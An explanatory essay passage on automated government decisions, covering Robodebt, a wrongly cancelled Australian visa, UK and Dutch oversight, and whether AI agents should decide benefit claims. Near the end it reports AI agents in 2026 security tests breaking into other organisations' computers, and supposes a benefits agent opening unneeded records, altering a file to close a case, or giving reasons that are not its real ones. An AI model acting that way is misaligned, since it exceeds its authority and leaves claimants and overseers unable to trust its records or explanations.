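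Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This is an improvement because it writes the distinction between real and nominal oversight into the statute. But agencies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, described this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

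Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records, but a public body can automate a decision using such data if the law authorises it and there is a substantial public interest.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the most practical account of meaningful human involvement. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. This has to happen in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks and later appeals are not enough. Designing the software doesn't count as involvement, nor does entering the data if the system then makes the decision. By these criteria, the Australian aged care assessors and delegates would not count as meaningfully involved, despite their many hours of interviews.

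In the same draft, the ICO says that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information, as opposed to "just applying a rule that a human has already set". Its example is a shop's payment system that rejects certain cards. This leaves a large gap, because a department could describe Robodebt in the same way, since officials had set the averaging rule and the software only applied it. The draft does treat a benefit decision based on profiling as automated, but the status of conventional benefit calculations is unclear. The ICO could fix this in the final version, which its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed as forthcoming in November.

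The Act also lets ministers declare by regulation, with Parliament's approval, that a kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. It sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the restrictions if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", a condition that might be met even if nobody uses the opportunity.

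An organisation that claims meaningful human involvement does not have to provide the safeguards, so it has a strong incentive to call its system "decision support". Inside Privacy reports that British employers often used this label for recruitment tools that had no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) likewise refers to evidence of inconsistent practice. If the claim is false, the person affected still has the legal rights but may never learn of them, because the agency has told them that an official decided.

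Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation should enquire into the AI's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. He bases this on the *Tameside* judgment of 1976, in which the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer the right legal question. The education secretary had ordered a council to drop its plan to keep grammar schools, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

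This would cover decisions that fall outside the new Act's safeguards, and it puts the duty on the authority instead of the junior official who signs. However, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its enquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes. Either way, somebody has to bring a case, and the authority could defend it much better if it had planted errors in its reviewers' queue and recorded how many they caught.

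## Appeals, audits and the power to stop a faulty system

An appeal can correct a wrong decision without fixing what caused it. The system then makes the same mistake about other people, most of whom never appeal. Fixing the cause requires someone who can see a pattern across many cases and has the power to change the rule, the software or the records.

### One incomplete entry in a visa record

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa, which lets someone stay lawfully until the government decides the main application. The Department of Home Affairs refused the protection visa, so he applied for merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders a decision and can replace it with a better one.

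The Administrative Appeals Tribunal sent Mr D's part of the case to one division and his family's to another, and declined his request to hear the two parts together. The first division set aside the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later the second division did the same for his wife. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first division had already dealt with his application. When the department recorded this second decision, it wrote only that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and left out the reason.

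In October 2023, that entry caused the department's system to cancel his bridging visa automatically under a rule for people who have not made a proper application for review, even though Mr D had made one and won.

Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told him to apply again. It rejected his first application on the false ground that he had no pending protection claim. It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation, which had happened because the department had not checked its own papers. When Mr D complained, the department replied that a decision could not be reviewed once made and that he should stop complaining. By then his employer had suspended him and the family had no income. The department granted his third application more than two months after the cancellation.

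The Ombudsman attributes both rejections to the department but doesn't say whether officials or software made them. Either way, nobody compared the tribunal's decision with the entry in the record, a check that would have taken a few minutes and required no knowledge of the software.

The new visa corrected only Mr D's case. Another applicant could lose a visa in the same way if the tribunal splits a family's case and the department again records the result without the reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore also recommended that the department review how it records tribunal decisions, why the correction took so long and whether its automated process had enough safeguards. The department agreed to all six recommendations, which included apologies and help with claiming compensation. The recommendations did not include a search for other people who had lost visas because of similar entries.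 The department could find them by listing the visas cancelled under this rule and reading the tribunal's decision in each file. This would matter most for people who, unlike Mr D, had no lawyer.

### About 210 rulings against averaging

The same tribunal heard appeals against Robodebt's averaged debts. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts about 210 decisions in which the tribunal's first tier ruled against the scheme. The department appealed none of them. It accepted each result for the person who had won but kept averaging other people's incomes.

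If Mia, the warehouse worker with a false debt of $5,525, had taken her case to the tribunal and won, she would no longer have owed anything. But a colleague who lost his job on the same day and received the same letter would still have had to pay. He could not have learned from her case, because the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its social security decisions.

An appeal by the department would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which held public hearings and published its reasons. If the department had lost there, it would have had to stop averaging for everyone. The Royal Commission found that the department avoided appealing for this reason. A loss in private affected only the debt in dispute, so the department could lose every such case and keep averaging for other people.

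Only about 400 of the 794,000 debts in Carney's count, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two stages of internal review, though the law required only one. The department also often delayed the formal decision that a person needed before they could appeal. Nobody knows how many people gave up along the way, because the department had not labelled the debts that came from averaging. To find the tribunal cases, officials working for the Royal Commission had to search files by hand for people who had supposedly earned exactly the same amount every fortnight.

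The Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the scheme as a whole, and did so in 2017. But the departments gave the office incomplete information, and the anti-corruption commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the office. According to Carney's summary of the Royal Commission's findings, the office also wanted to stay on good terms with the government, did not use strong powers it had, and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Its 2017 report then helped the department defend the debts.

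### What ended the scheme

Lawsuits ended Robodebt. Victoria Legal Aid first acted for Madeleine Masterton, who sued in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. The litigation led the government to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion. After receiving it, the department told staff on 19 November 2019 to stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, the government consented to a court order declaring that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

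The department running the scheme stopped averaging before the Federal Court made its order, because it expected to lose. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) to the Royal Commission nevertheless credits the court's finding with ending the scheme. The order concerned only Amato's debt, but it was public, and the reasoning applied to every other debt based only on an average.

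This was a fragile way to stop a scheme of that size. It depended on a legal aid body willing to fund a test case and on a second client after the department cancelled the first client's debt. It was also slow. By February 2017 some people had won at the tribunal. The department had begun 220,439 reviews under the online scheme before 2017 and began another 928,751 afterwards, according to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response. If the department had applied the early rulings to everyone, it could have spared most of the people it pursued.

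### Technological due process

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described the underlying problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law has one set of safeguards for making rules, such as public notice and a chance to comment, and another for deciding individual cases, such as a hearing. Software does both jobs. A programmer who mistranslates a regulation changes the rule for everyone without public comment, and a claimant's later hearing is usually about the facts of that claimant's case. Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007.

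Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Agencies would publish their code and test it regularly against invented cases with known answers. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result.

Citron also argued that when courts decide how much procedure the government owes someone, they should count the benefit to other people. American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost of extra safeguards. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to examine the software that produced Mia's debt. That is nine times what she supposedly owes, so a court looking only at her case would probably refuse. But spread over the 99,404 people who had averaged debts by January 2017, the examination would cost about 50 cents each.

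An audit trail would have helped Mr D by showing both the incomplete entry and the rule that the software applied to it. It would have done less about Robodebt, because officials already knew that the software averaged incomes and had legal advice casting doubt on the practice. Citron's proposals work best against mistakes that an agency doesn't know about or would want to fix.

### Carney's test of the new safeguards

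Carney was a part-time member of the tribunal for nearly forty years and ruled against Robodebt himself, so he has inside knowledge but also a stake in the argument. In his 2026 article, he considers how well Australia's reforms would work against a lawful scheme that was otherwise identical to Robodebt. He concludes that they protect individuals fairly well but do much less to prevent mass harm.

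The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an earlier tribunal in October 2024, can publish anonymised versions of important decisions. It can send significant cases to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must take into account. Its president can also refer a systemic problem to ministers, to the department or to the Administrative Review Council, a revived body that monitors how the government makes and reviews decisions. A department must tell the council within three months what it has done about a referral, but it doesn't have to fix the problem. A 2025 Act requires agency heads and their staff to help the Ombudsman's investigations and gives the Ombudsman's office wider access to records.

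Much still depends on how the tribunal uses these powers. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 but had published only 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Second-tier social security hearings, which were public under the old tribunal, are now private.

The first referral concerned income apportionment. For years, when someone's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights, the computer system had divided the earnings between them in a way the law did not allow, causing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. A tribunal panel ruled on the problem in 2024, and the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. The president referred the issue that December, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. The government eventually dealt with the past errors through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme that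 Carney calls arbitrary. The tribunal never detected the unlawful cancellation of job seekers' payments.

Carney argues for going further because software works so fast that a safeguard that depends on complaints will usually come too late. In his view, a government that expects large savings from a scheme will not announce it before the budget, so the public cannot be consulted beforehand. He therefore wants any such scheme to start as a trial that can still be changed, even if that reduces the savings. He also wants the algorithms used in welfare published in full, and a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints.

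He would not let the regulator apply lighter rules to systems classed as low-risk. Each apportionment error was small, so an official assessing the system in advance might well have classed it as low-risk.

The figure of one in 2,000 supports his argument less than it appears to. It comes from a period when the department was obstructing appeals, and the reforms have removed some of those obstacles. More importantly, the old tribunal heard enough cases to show what was wrong. It ruled against averaging about 210 times, and a single ruling would have been enough if the department had applied it to everyone. Robodebt therefore shows that governments must respond to rulings more than it shows that appeals are too rare to reveal a faulty rule. Carney's point about rarity applies better to errors like the one in Mr D's record, which might affect only a few people and never reach a tribunal.

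A regulator could also fail as the Ombudsman did, by having strong powers and not using them, so its independence would matter at least as much as its powers. A democratic objection is that an unelected regulator should not be able to block a harsh but lawful scheme that Parliament knowingly passed. This objection is weaker when the regulator stops a system for misapplying Parliament's own rules.

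When an algorithm selects people for fraud checks, publishing it in full lets people learn the criteria and try to avoid meeting them. This doesn't justify hiding a formula that calculates a benefit or a debt, because that formula should follow the law, which is already public.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Ombudsman's report on aged care relied on two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, covering explanations, review and published algorithms (Recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider setting up a monitoring body or giving the job to an existing one (Recommendation 17.2). Neither recommendation mentions a power to stop a system.

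The government accepted both in November 2023. Because the Commission had asked it only to "consider" these reforms, acceptance committed it to very little, though the introduction to its response also promised to develop a framework. It refused a related suggestion to repeal the automatic exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information law, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private. That is a good reason to protect their discussions, but it does not justify keeping a scheme's calculation rules secret just because they appeared in a Cabinet paper.

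Brookes's *Robodebt ruins* reported that the government had set aside more than $10 million for the framework and the revived council. The Attorney-General's Department then released a consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, in November 2024. It drew more than 40 submissions, including the Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025), which called for law reform to prevent avoidable harm like that caused by Robodebt. Carney criticises the consultation paper for leaving out monitoring and enforcement, the whole subject of recommendation 17.2. In August 2025 the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* still described the department as "considering" a framework.

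In July 2026 the government again promised to develop a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, as Pollock reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). On 7 September the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The bill would also generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The site lists no progress since she introduced the bill.

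More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia has neither the framework nor the monitoring body. In November 2026 the government announced an AI regulator, but White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the regulator's job as overseeing the companies that develop the most advanced AI. That would not cover a department's benefit calculations. From 10 December 2026, a smaller reform will require privacy policies to disclose the use of computer programs in significant decisions about people, but not to explain how the programs work.

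### Registers and auditors in other countries

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. In early 2024, Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the requirement began. Departments have added dozens since that report.

Journalists, lawyers and claimants can learn from a register that a system exists and then ask about it. There is little evidence that registers expose errors directly, and agencies write their own entries. The British welfare department had an internal analysis showing that a model for detecting fraud in benefit claims selected some groups disproportionately. The public learned of it in December 2024 through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, rather than from the register. An entry for Robodebt could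 have accurately described the software as comparing tax and benefit records without revealing that its debts were unlawful.

Auditors with access to the systems have found more. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government*, published by the Netherlands Court of Audit in 2022, found that six of the nine did not meet the court's basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime-prediction model for bias. The auditors chose which systems to examine and what to ask, and did not have to wait for a complaint.

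Rotterdam's audit office examined a model that the city used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. In 2021 it warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year. The city had also received other criticism, so the audit may not have been the only reason. In 2023 journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data. They found that it gave higher risk scores to groups including women, parents and people who did not speak Dutch well, which supports the auditors' warning.

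These examples suggest that Australia would gain more from recommendation 17.2 than from a register alone. The auditor would have to test each system against the statute, as the Ombudsman advised after the cancellation of job seekers' payments, and would need a way to make the department act on its findings.

### Pausing a system while the law is unsettled

An auditor or ombudsman can usually only recommend that an agency stop using a faulty system. Services Australia has promised to pause any automated system that no longer meets its requirements, but the agency itself decides whether a system still meets them. Such a promise is weak protection, given that the employment department kept cancelling job seekers' payments for months after lawyers raised doubts.

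Parliament could require an agency that loses on a general point of law to choose, within perhaps 28 days, between appealing in public and applying the ruling to everyone in the same position. The agency would have to pause adverse decisions that depended on the disputed rule until a higher body decided. This requirement would have prevented the department that ran Robodebt from accepting 210 defeats in private.

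A first-tier tribunal will sometimes be wrong, and the agency would then have paused a lawful system. In the apportionment dispute, the courts later disagreed with the tribunal about how to correct the error. The department had suspended recovery without cancelling the debts, so it could still collect whatever people turned out to owe. A pause of this kind mostly just delays the government, whereas two months without income can leave a family like Mr D's with unpaid rent that a later apology does not fix.

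## How discretion differs when an AI agent holds it

Unlike the Robodebt software, an AI agent decides its steps as it works, so it may ask two people with similar files different questions that nobody planned in advance. Agents could therefore do much of the work that the older systems took away from caseworkers, but they would also make choices that no statute or manager had authorized them to make.

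### An agent handles Dana's missed appointment

Suppose the agency assigns the case of Dana's missed appointment to an AI agent. The agent has the statute, a page of instructions and four tools: the appointment records, Dana's benefit file, a messaging service and the form that records a decision. Its instructions are to find out why she missed the appointment, treat her fairly and close the case promptly.

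| Step | What the agent does | Caseworker task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the file | Finds no check-in on Tuesday, but a year of attended appointments before it | Investigating |
| Calls a tool | Searches Tuesday's check-ins to see whether reception recorded anybody that hour | Investigating |
| Chooses what to ask | Messages Dana to ask whether she came and, if not, what happened and whether she could have rung | Investigating |
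| Applies the statute | Judges whether a broken-down bus is a "reasonable excuse" for someone with a working phone | Interpreting the rule |
| Compares results | Weighs a warning against the loss of a week's payment | Choosing the outcome |
| Checks for hardship | If this is a third breach, looks at her rent and considers the hardship clause | Making an exception |
| Finishes | Drafts a letter for a caseworker, or submits the form itself | Depends on who has the final choice |

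Now suppose Dana doesn't answer the message. The instructions don't say how long to wait. The agent could send a reminder, ring her, wait two more weeks or take her silence to mean she has no excuse. Michigan's fraud software also penalised people for not replying, but somebody had fixed its deadline in advance, and a lawyer could find and challenge it. The agent might wait two days in one case and nine in the next, without anyone having chosen either limit.

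The agent can choose how long Dana has to reply, but nobody gave it the authority to make that choice. Strictly speaking, then, this isn't discretion. An agent also has this power without authority when the statute says "must". If it finds a penalty too harsh, it could accept a weak excuse to avoid imposing it, as the Australian officers were tempted to do.

The agency can narrow these gaps by writing "wait 14 days and send two reminders" into the instructions. The agency can also remove choices by accident. If the decision form offers only "excuse accepted" and "stop payment", the agent cannot send a warning, no matter how well it understands Dana's circumstances.

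Whether the agent drafts or submits matters a great deal, but a caseworker who approves its drafts doesn't control everything. The caseworker sees a letter saying that Dana gave no excuse, but the letter doesn't show that the agent waited only two days or never checked whether reception was recording anyone that morning.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

Most of the projects in the news in the second half of 2026 were pilots or aids for staff. Google had begun testing a version of its Gemini AI with selected American agencies, including the state of Missouri and the federal health department. EconoTimes' *Google Starts Private Preview of AI Service for Select U.S. Agencies* says the service is meant to reduce manual work and leave consequential decisions to employees. Kelley's (2026) *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots* reports that the health department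 was also planning a pilot for staff who needed more than a chatbot.

Britain's benefits department was testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The model is a selection model, not an agent, so the closest precedent is the Dutch risk model, where the harm depended largely on what happened to people after the model picked them.

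Other reports leave the AI's role unclear. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes American states running unemployment claims, court cases and permits through AI. That could mean anything from sorting documents to deciding claims.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that it was launched in August 2026 and aims to use AI agents for half of all government operations, services and tasks within two years. By the end of November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform called FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents inside secure government infrastructure, according to Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026). Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reports that 17 companies have joined. Dubai's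 separate programme was still assessing hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies in October, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). A government could reach the 50 per cent target with agents that answer questions and book appointments, so we can tell little from the target about who will decide whether to stop someone's benefit.

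None of these reports describes an agent that cancels benefits or raises debts by itself. Staff shortages could give agents that power without any formal decision. In October an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency has too few staff to read an agent's drafts, staff will approve them unread, and the agent will in effect be making the decisions.

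### How well models apply rules and rank people

Benefit rules often contain exceptions to exceptions. Being abroad for more than six months might disqualify a resident, but not if she went for medical treatment, unless she could have had that treatment at home. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading language models on such rules. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy was 90 per cent, and the errors were seven false negatives, presumably people who qualified but whom the model turned down. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to improve the result, false negatives fell to four, but 20 false positives appeared and accuracy dropped to 65 per cent.

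The figures imply only about 70 test cases, so another set of rules could give quite different results. They still show that an agency that noticed wrongful refusals and told its agent to take more care over exceptions could more than triple its total errors without realising it. In a benefits office, the extra errors would mostly cost the government money, but if the agent were deciding whether someone owed a debt, the same kind of error would produce false debts.

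*Confidently Wrong* also presents its developers' own product as the solution. In that product, a language model translates the law into code, and conventional software then applies the code to each person. The product matched the test's formal rules every time, as any software that follows a specification exactly must. The software that cancelled job seekers' payments also followed its specification, but the specification was out of date. Dividing the work this way removes one source of error, and lawyers can read the rules before anyone uses them. But it suits a rule about whether someone has spent six months abroad much better than one about whether they have a "reasonable excuse".

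There is no formula for checking a ranking of people by need. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help with homelessness in St. Louis. The models saw two households at a time and chose which should get longer-term housing. The researchers combined thousands of these choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole process with the same model.

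The rankings from different runs had little in common. Their correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A family could be near the top in one run and near the bottom in the next, although nothing about it had changed. The rankings also had almost no relationship to the scores the city used. In several of them, a blank answer was among the strongest influences on a household's place.

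These results come from two very small models, which the researchers chose because they had to keep the questionnaires on their own computers. In a separate test with ten published pairs of households, they used larger models, including GPT-4. Those models mostly made the same choice each time they were given the same pair, but they didn't follow one principle across pairs. Sometimes they favoured the household in greater need and sometimes the one more likely to do well, much as members of the public had done with the same pairs. Current models are far more capable than any of these, so the correlations are not a sound basis for predicting how an agent would perform today.

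A model that disagrees with the city's scores is also not necessarily wrong. For families and young people, neither the scores nor the models predicted which households caseworkers had placed in housing. Critics have also accused the main scoring questionnaire of bias. The models' instability is more troubling than their disagreement with the scores, because the same facts should not produce two different answers. An agency would normally run each case once, so the person affected would never find out.

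There is less evidence about how models treat different groups in benefits cases. Pokharel and colleagues cite research on transplants in which small changes to the input shifted the results for different demographic groups, but patients competing for a kidney are in a different position from Dana. An agency could test its agent directly by giving it the same file a thousand times under different names. The same test would not work on a caseworker, who would soon notice the repetition.

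### Principles that leave the choice open

When neither the statute nor its instructions settle a case, the agent's choice depends on its training. In a process called alignment, developers train language models to follow general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the latitude these principles leave "alignment discretion" and measure it using ideas from legal theory.

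One study used two public datasets in which people had compared two chatbot answers and marked the better one. For each pair, GPT-4o judged which answer better fitted each of 21 principles. The principles settled which answer was better only when all those that favoured an answer favoured the same one. In 15 to 20 per cent of pairs, at least two principles conflicted, and in others no principle favoured either answer.

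Even then, people chose the answer that went against the principles 29 per cent of the time in one dataset and 14 per cent in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some of them may reflect GPT-4o's mistakes about what a principle required.

The researchers also worked out which principles people and models put first when principles conflicted. On one dataset, GPT-4o disagreed with the human judges about the order of 35 per cent of pairs of principles. DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with them on 53 per cent, no better than the 50 per cent expected from an unrelated ranking. On the other dataset, the figures were 25 per cent for GPT-4o and 16 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Training two smaller models on people's preferences did not bring their priorities closer to people's.

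The models are from 2024 and earlier, and the conversations were about chatbot safety, not benefits. But Dana's agent faces the same kind of conflict. If she doesn't reply, the agent can wait, which may be fairer to her, or decide now, which would close the case promptly. The instructions list both fairness and promptness as aims without ranking them, so the model's training determines which one takes priority. An agency could therefore publish the instructions without disclosing the rule that decided her case.

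Testing raises a related problem. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that a model faced with an unclear request may ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse or offer something more limited, and that multiple-choice tests can't measure how often it does each. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 500 complete files and compares its decisions with those of experts. The agent could score perfectly and still fail claimants like Dana in real use, because the test files already include the explanation it would have to ask her for. To detect this failure, the test would have to start with an incomplete file and let the agent decide whether to ask for more.

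### From the inquiries to agents

The findings of the inquiries suggest an argument against letting agents decide cases:

1. Automated systems harmed people because agencies had stopped caseworkers from investigating, interpreting, choosing outcomes or making exceptions.
2. An agency that gives cases to an agent takes caseworkers off the same tasks.
3. An agent's mistakes can reach thousands of people before anybody stops it.
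4. The people affected cannot rely on the agent's reasons, and no official answers for its choice.
5. So agents will do similar harm unless caseworkers make the adverse decisions.

Automation only partly removed people from these decisions. In the manual version of Robodebt, staff raised debts based on averaged income by hand, and Dutch officials read parents' files themselves. These systems lacked anyone who could establish the facts and act on them, which a person who must follow a bad procedure cannot do.

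This weakens the inference from caseworkers to agents, because an agent might be able to do both. In Mia's case, an agent could notice that she had claimed benefits for half the year and write to the warehouse to find out when she left. It could also listen if she had something new to say.

An agent would investigate a case only if the agency allowed it. Robodebt's managers told officers to stop looking through files they already had, and managers with the same savings target could give an agent the same instruction. The agent would comply without asking how averaging could possibly work. Its investigations would also depend on people outside the agency. It could write to 20,000 employers a week, but someone in each payroll office would still have to answer.

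The premise about scale is the strongest. Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide 200 cases a week that all depend on what counts as a reasonable excuse, and each caseworker has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the phrase. On average, five of them will misread it and get 1,000 cases a week wrong. If one agent with the same 5 per cent chance replaces them, the average is still 1,000, but the agency will get either none or all 20,000 wrong. The caseworkers' errors would also be easier to notice, because people with the same excuse would get different answers from different caseworkers.

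Buying agents from several companies might not help much. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from three developers, prioritized their principles in broadly similar ways. They also point out that legal precedents develop slowly, case by case, whereas a model's way of resolving conflicts spreads to millions of interactions as soon as its developer releases it. And because a model can vary from run to run, an agency could get both the same misreading in every case, as with software, and unexplained differences between similar claimants, as with caseworkers.

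Schmitz and Bryson add that a bureaucracy depends on staff having different moral outlooks, because such staff correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle. This variety disappears if one system replaces many people. Robodebt supports this argument only in part, since officers saw the flaw at their first briefing but managers ignored their objections.

A shared error is, however, easier to repair once somebody has found it. An agency that corrects its agent can rerun every past case and list the people whose result changes. The department that ran Robodebt could not easily have done this, because it had not labelled its averaged debts. This advantage depends on the agency keeping the files, instructions and model version it used at the time.

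AI agents can also take steps that their operators haven't authorised. Some did so during security tests in 2026, including breaking into other organisations' computers. An agent in a benefits office might open records it doesn't need, or change one to make a case easier to close. The inquiries offer little guidance on this risk. Robodebt's software, for example, did harm while doing roughly what its designers had intended.

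The risk grows as agents connect the databases of several departments. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials and found that data protection and security teams usually reviewed a project only when it began or changed. That suits software that does the same thing every day better than an agent that meets a new situation in every file. The sample is small and from one country, but the Australian agencies also failed to review their systems again once they were running.

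### Whether an agent's reasons are its real ones

Robodebt's notices did not explain the debts. An agent would write Dana a clear and polite explanation of why it had stopped her payment, but an untrue explanation could be worse than none. Suppose the letter says she lost the money because she didn't ring on the day, when the deciding factor was a blank field in her file. She would spend her appeal proving that her phone was broken, and she could lose the appeal even if she proved it.

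American law already deals with experts whose decisions outsiders can't easily judge. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that courts require government agencies to give the true reasons for a decision rather than plausible ones made up afterwards. Courts can also check whether an agency considered all the evidence, even if they can't tell whether its answer was right. Caputo is writing about AI systems that help regulate AI, but the same duties would make sense for an AI agent that decides benefit claims.

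Caseworkers also rationalise. An official who dislikes Dana's tone can stop her payment and write that her excuse was weak, and nobody can observe the official's actual reasoning. Caputo suggests that people may eventually understand an AI system's reasons better than those of a human agency, by studying the model's internal workings or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

An agency can already run a simpler check on an agent's stated reasons. If the agent says Dana lost her payment because she didn't ring, the agency can change that one fact, run the case again several times and see whether the result changes. If the agent still stops her payment when the file says she rang, the stated reason was at best incomplete. A tribunal can't do this with a caseworker, who will remember the case. So an agent's reasons deserve less trust than they seem to in a letter, but an agency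 that tests them could learn more about how its agent makes decisions than about how its staff do.

### Who answers for the choice

Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability needs someone who responds to penalties. Officials care about promotion, dismissal and prison, and the law uses these concerns to make them follow its purposes rather than their own. A government agency can retrain or switch off an AI agent, but can't make it fear a tribunal hearing.

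The law can still name a person as responsible. A deeming provision would treat the cancellation of Dana's payment as the Secretary's decision, which also avoids the problem in *Pintarich* of whether anyone had made a decision at all. The Secretary can answer for buying the agent, writing its instructions and ignoring complaints, but would never have heard of Dana, and so can't in any real sense answer for choosing to penalise her instead of warning her. A caseworker who stops her payment, by contrast, knows that a manager or a tribunal may ask why, and may hesitate as a result.

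For most of the tasks this matters little. If the agent wrongly concludes that Dana was absent, it is enough that someone is responsible for correcting the error. The gap is more serious when the law offers a real choice. Parliament wrote "may" so that somebody would weigh her circumstances and take responsibility for the result. Caputo notes that when the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An agency could similarly tell its AI agent what a penalty is for and when a warning is normally enough. More precise instructions would leave more of the choice with the agency.

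The conclusion that caseworkers must make every adverse decision is therefore too broad. The argument is a good reason to keep a person responsible for penalties that the law leaves to discretion, and to treat an agent's errors as a danger to everyone it deals with. It is a much weaker reason to keep agents from investigating facts. The older systems neglected that work, and overloaded caseworkers often could not do it properly either.

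### Time for every case

A proper enquiry into every Robodebt case could have needed more than 1,000 staff. Agents could make such enquiries affordable. In the Dutch files researchers reviewed, most parents who had not fully answered a request for information never got a reminder. An agent could have reminded all of them, in a language they read well, and told them which receipt was missing.

If individual consideration means that unexpected facts about a person can change the result, an agent that asks questions and takes the answers into account would give people more of it than Robodebt or the Dutch benefits department did. This is the best argument for using agents in benefits offices.

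An agency might still choose not to have an agent make enquiries. Governments removed investigation largely to save money, and even cheap enquiries cost more than none. People may also not tell an agent what it needs to know, just as many Australian job seekers did not disclose their circumstances until an official assessed them. Some people might find it easier to tell a machine about a violent partner, and others would refuse. An agency should find out how people respond before it relies on an agent to ask.

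Claimants can use agents too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how agents can explain complicated rules, check whether someone qualifies and look for benefits the person has never heard of. Agents can already write a legally coherent complaint. An agent with access to Mia's bank statements could have shown her that the department had spread her wages over months when she wasn't working, and then drafted her appeal. If many more people had appealed against Robodebt, the department would have found it harder to lose cases without attracting public attention.

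Public bodies may not cope with the extra work. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected 84 possible cases of AI causing a surge in demand, from 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55 per cent in 2025 and largely blamed claims written with AI. The evidence that AI caused the surges is uneven, since only some of them began around the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The researchers expect the greatest near-term risk for services that are complicated and worth a lot of money to the applicant, as many benefits are.

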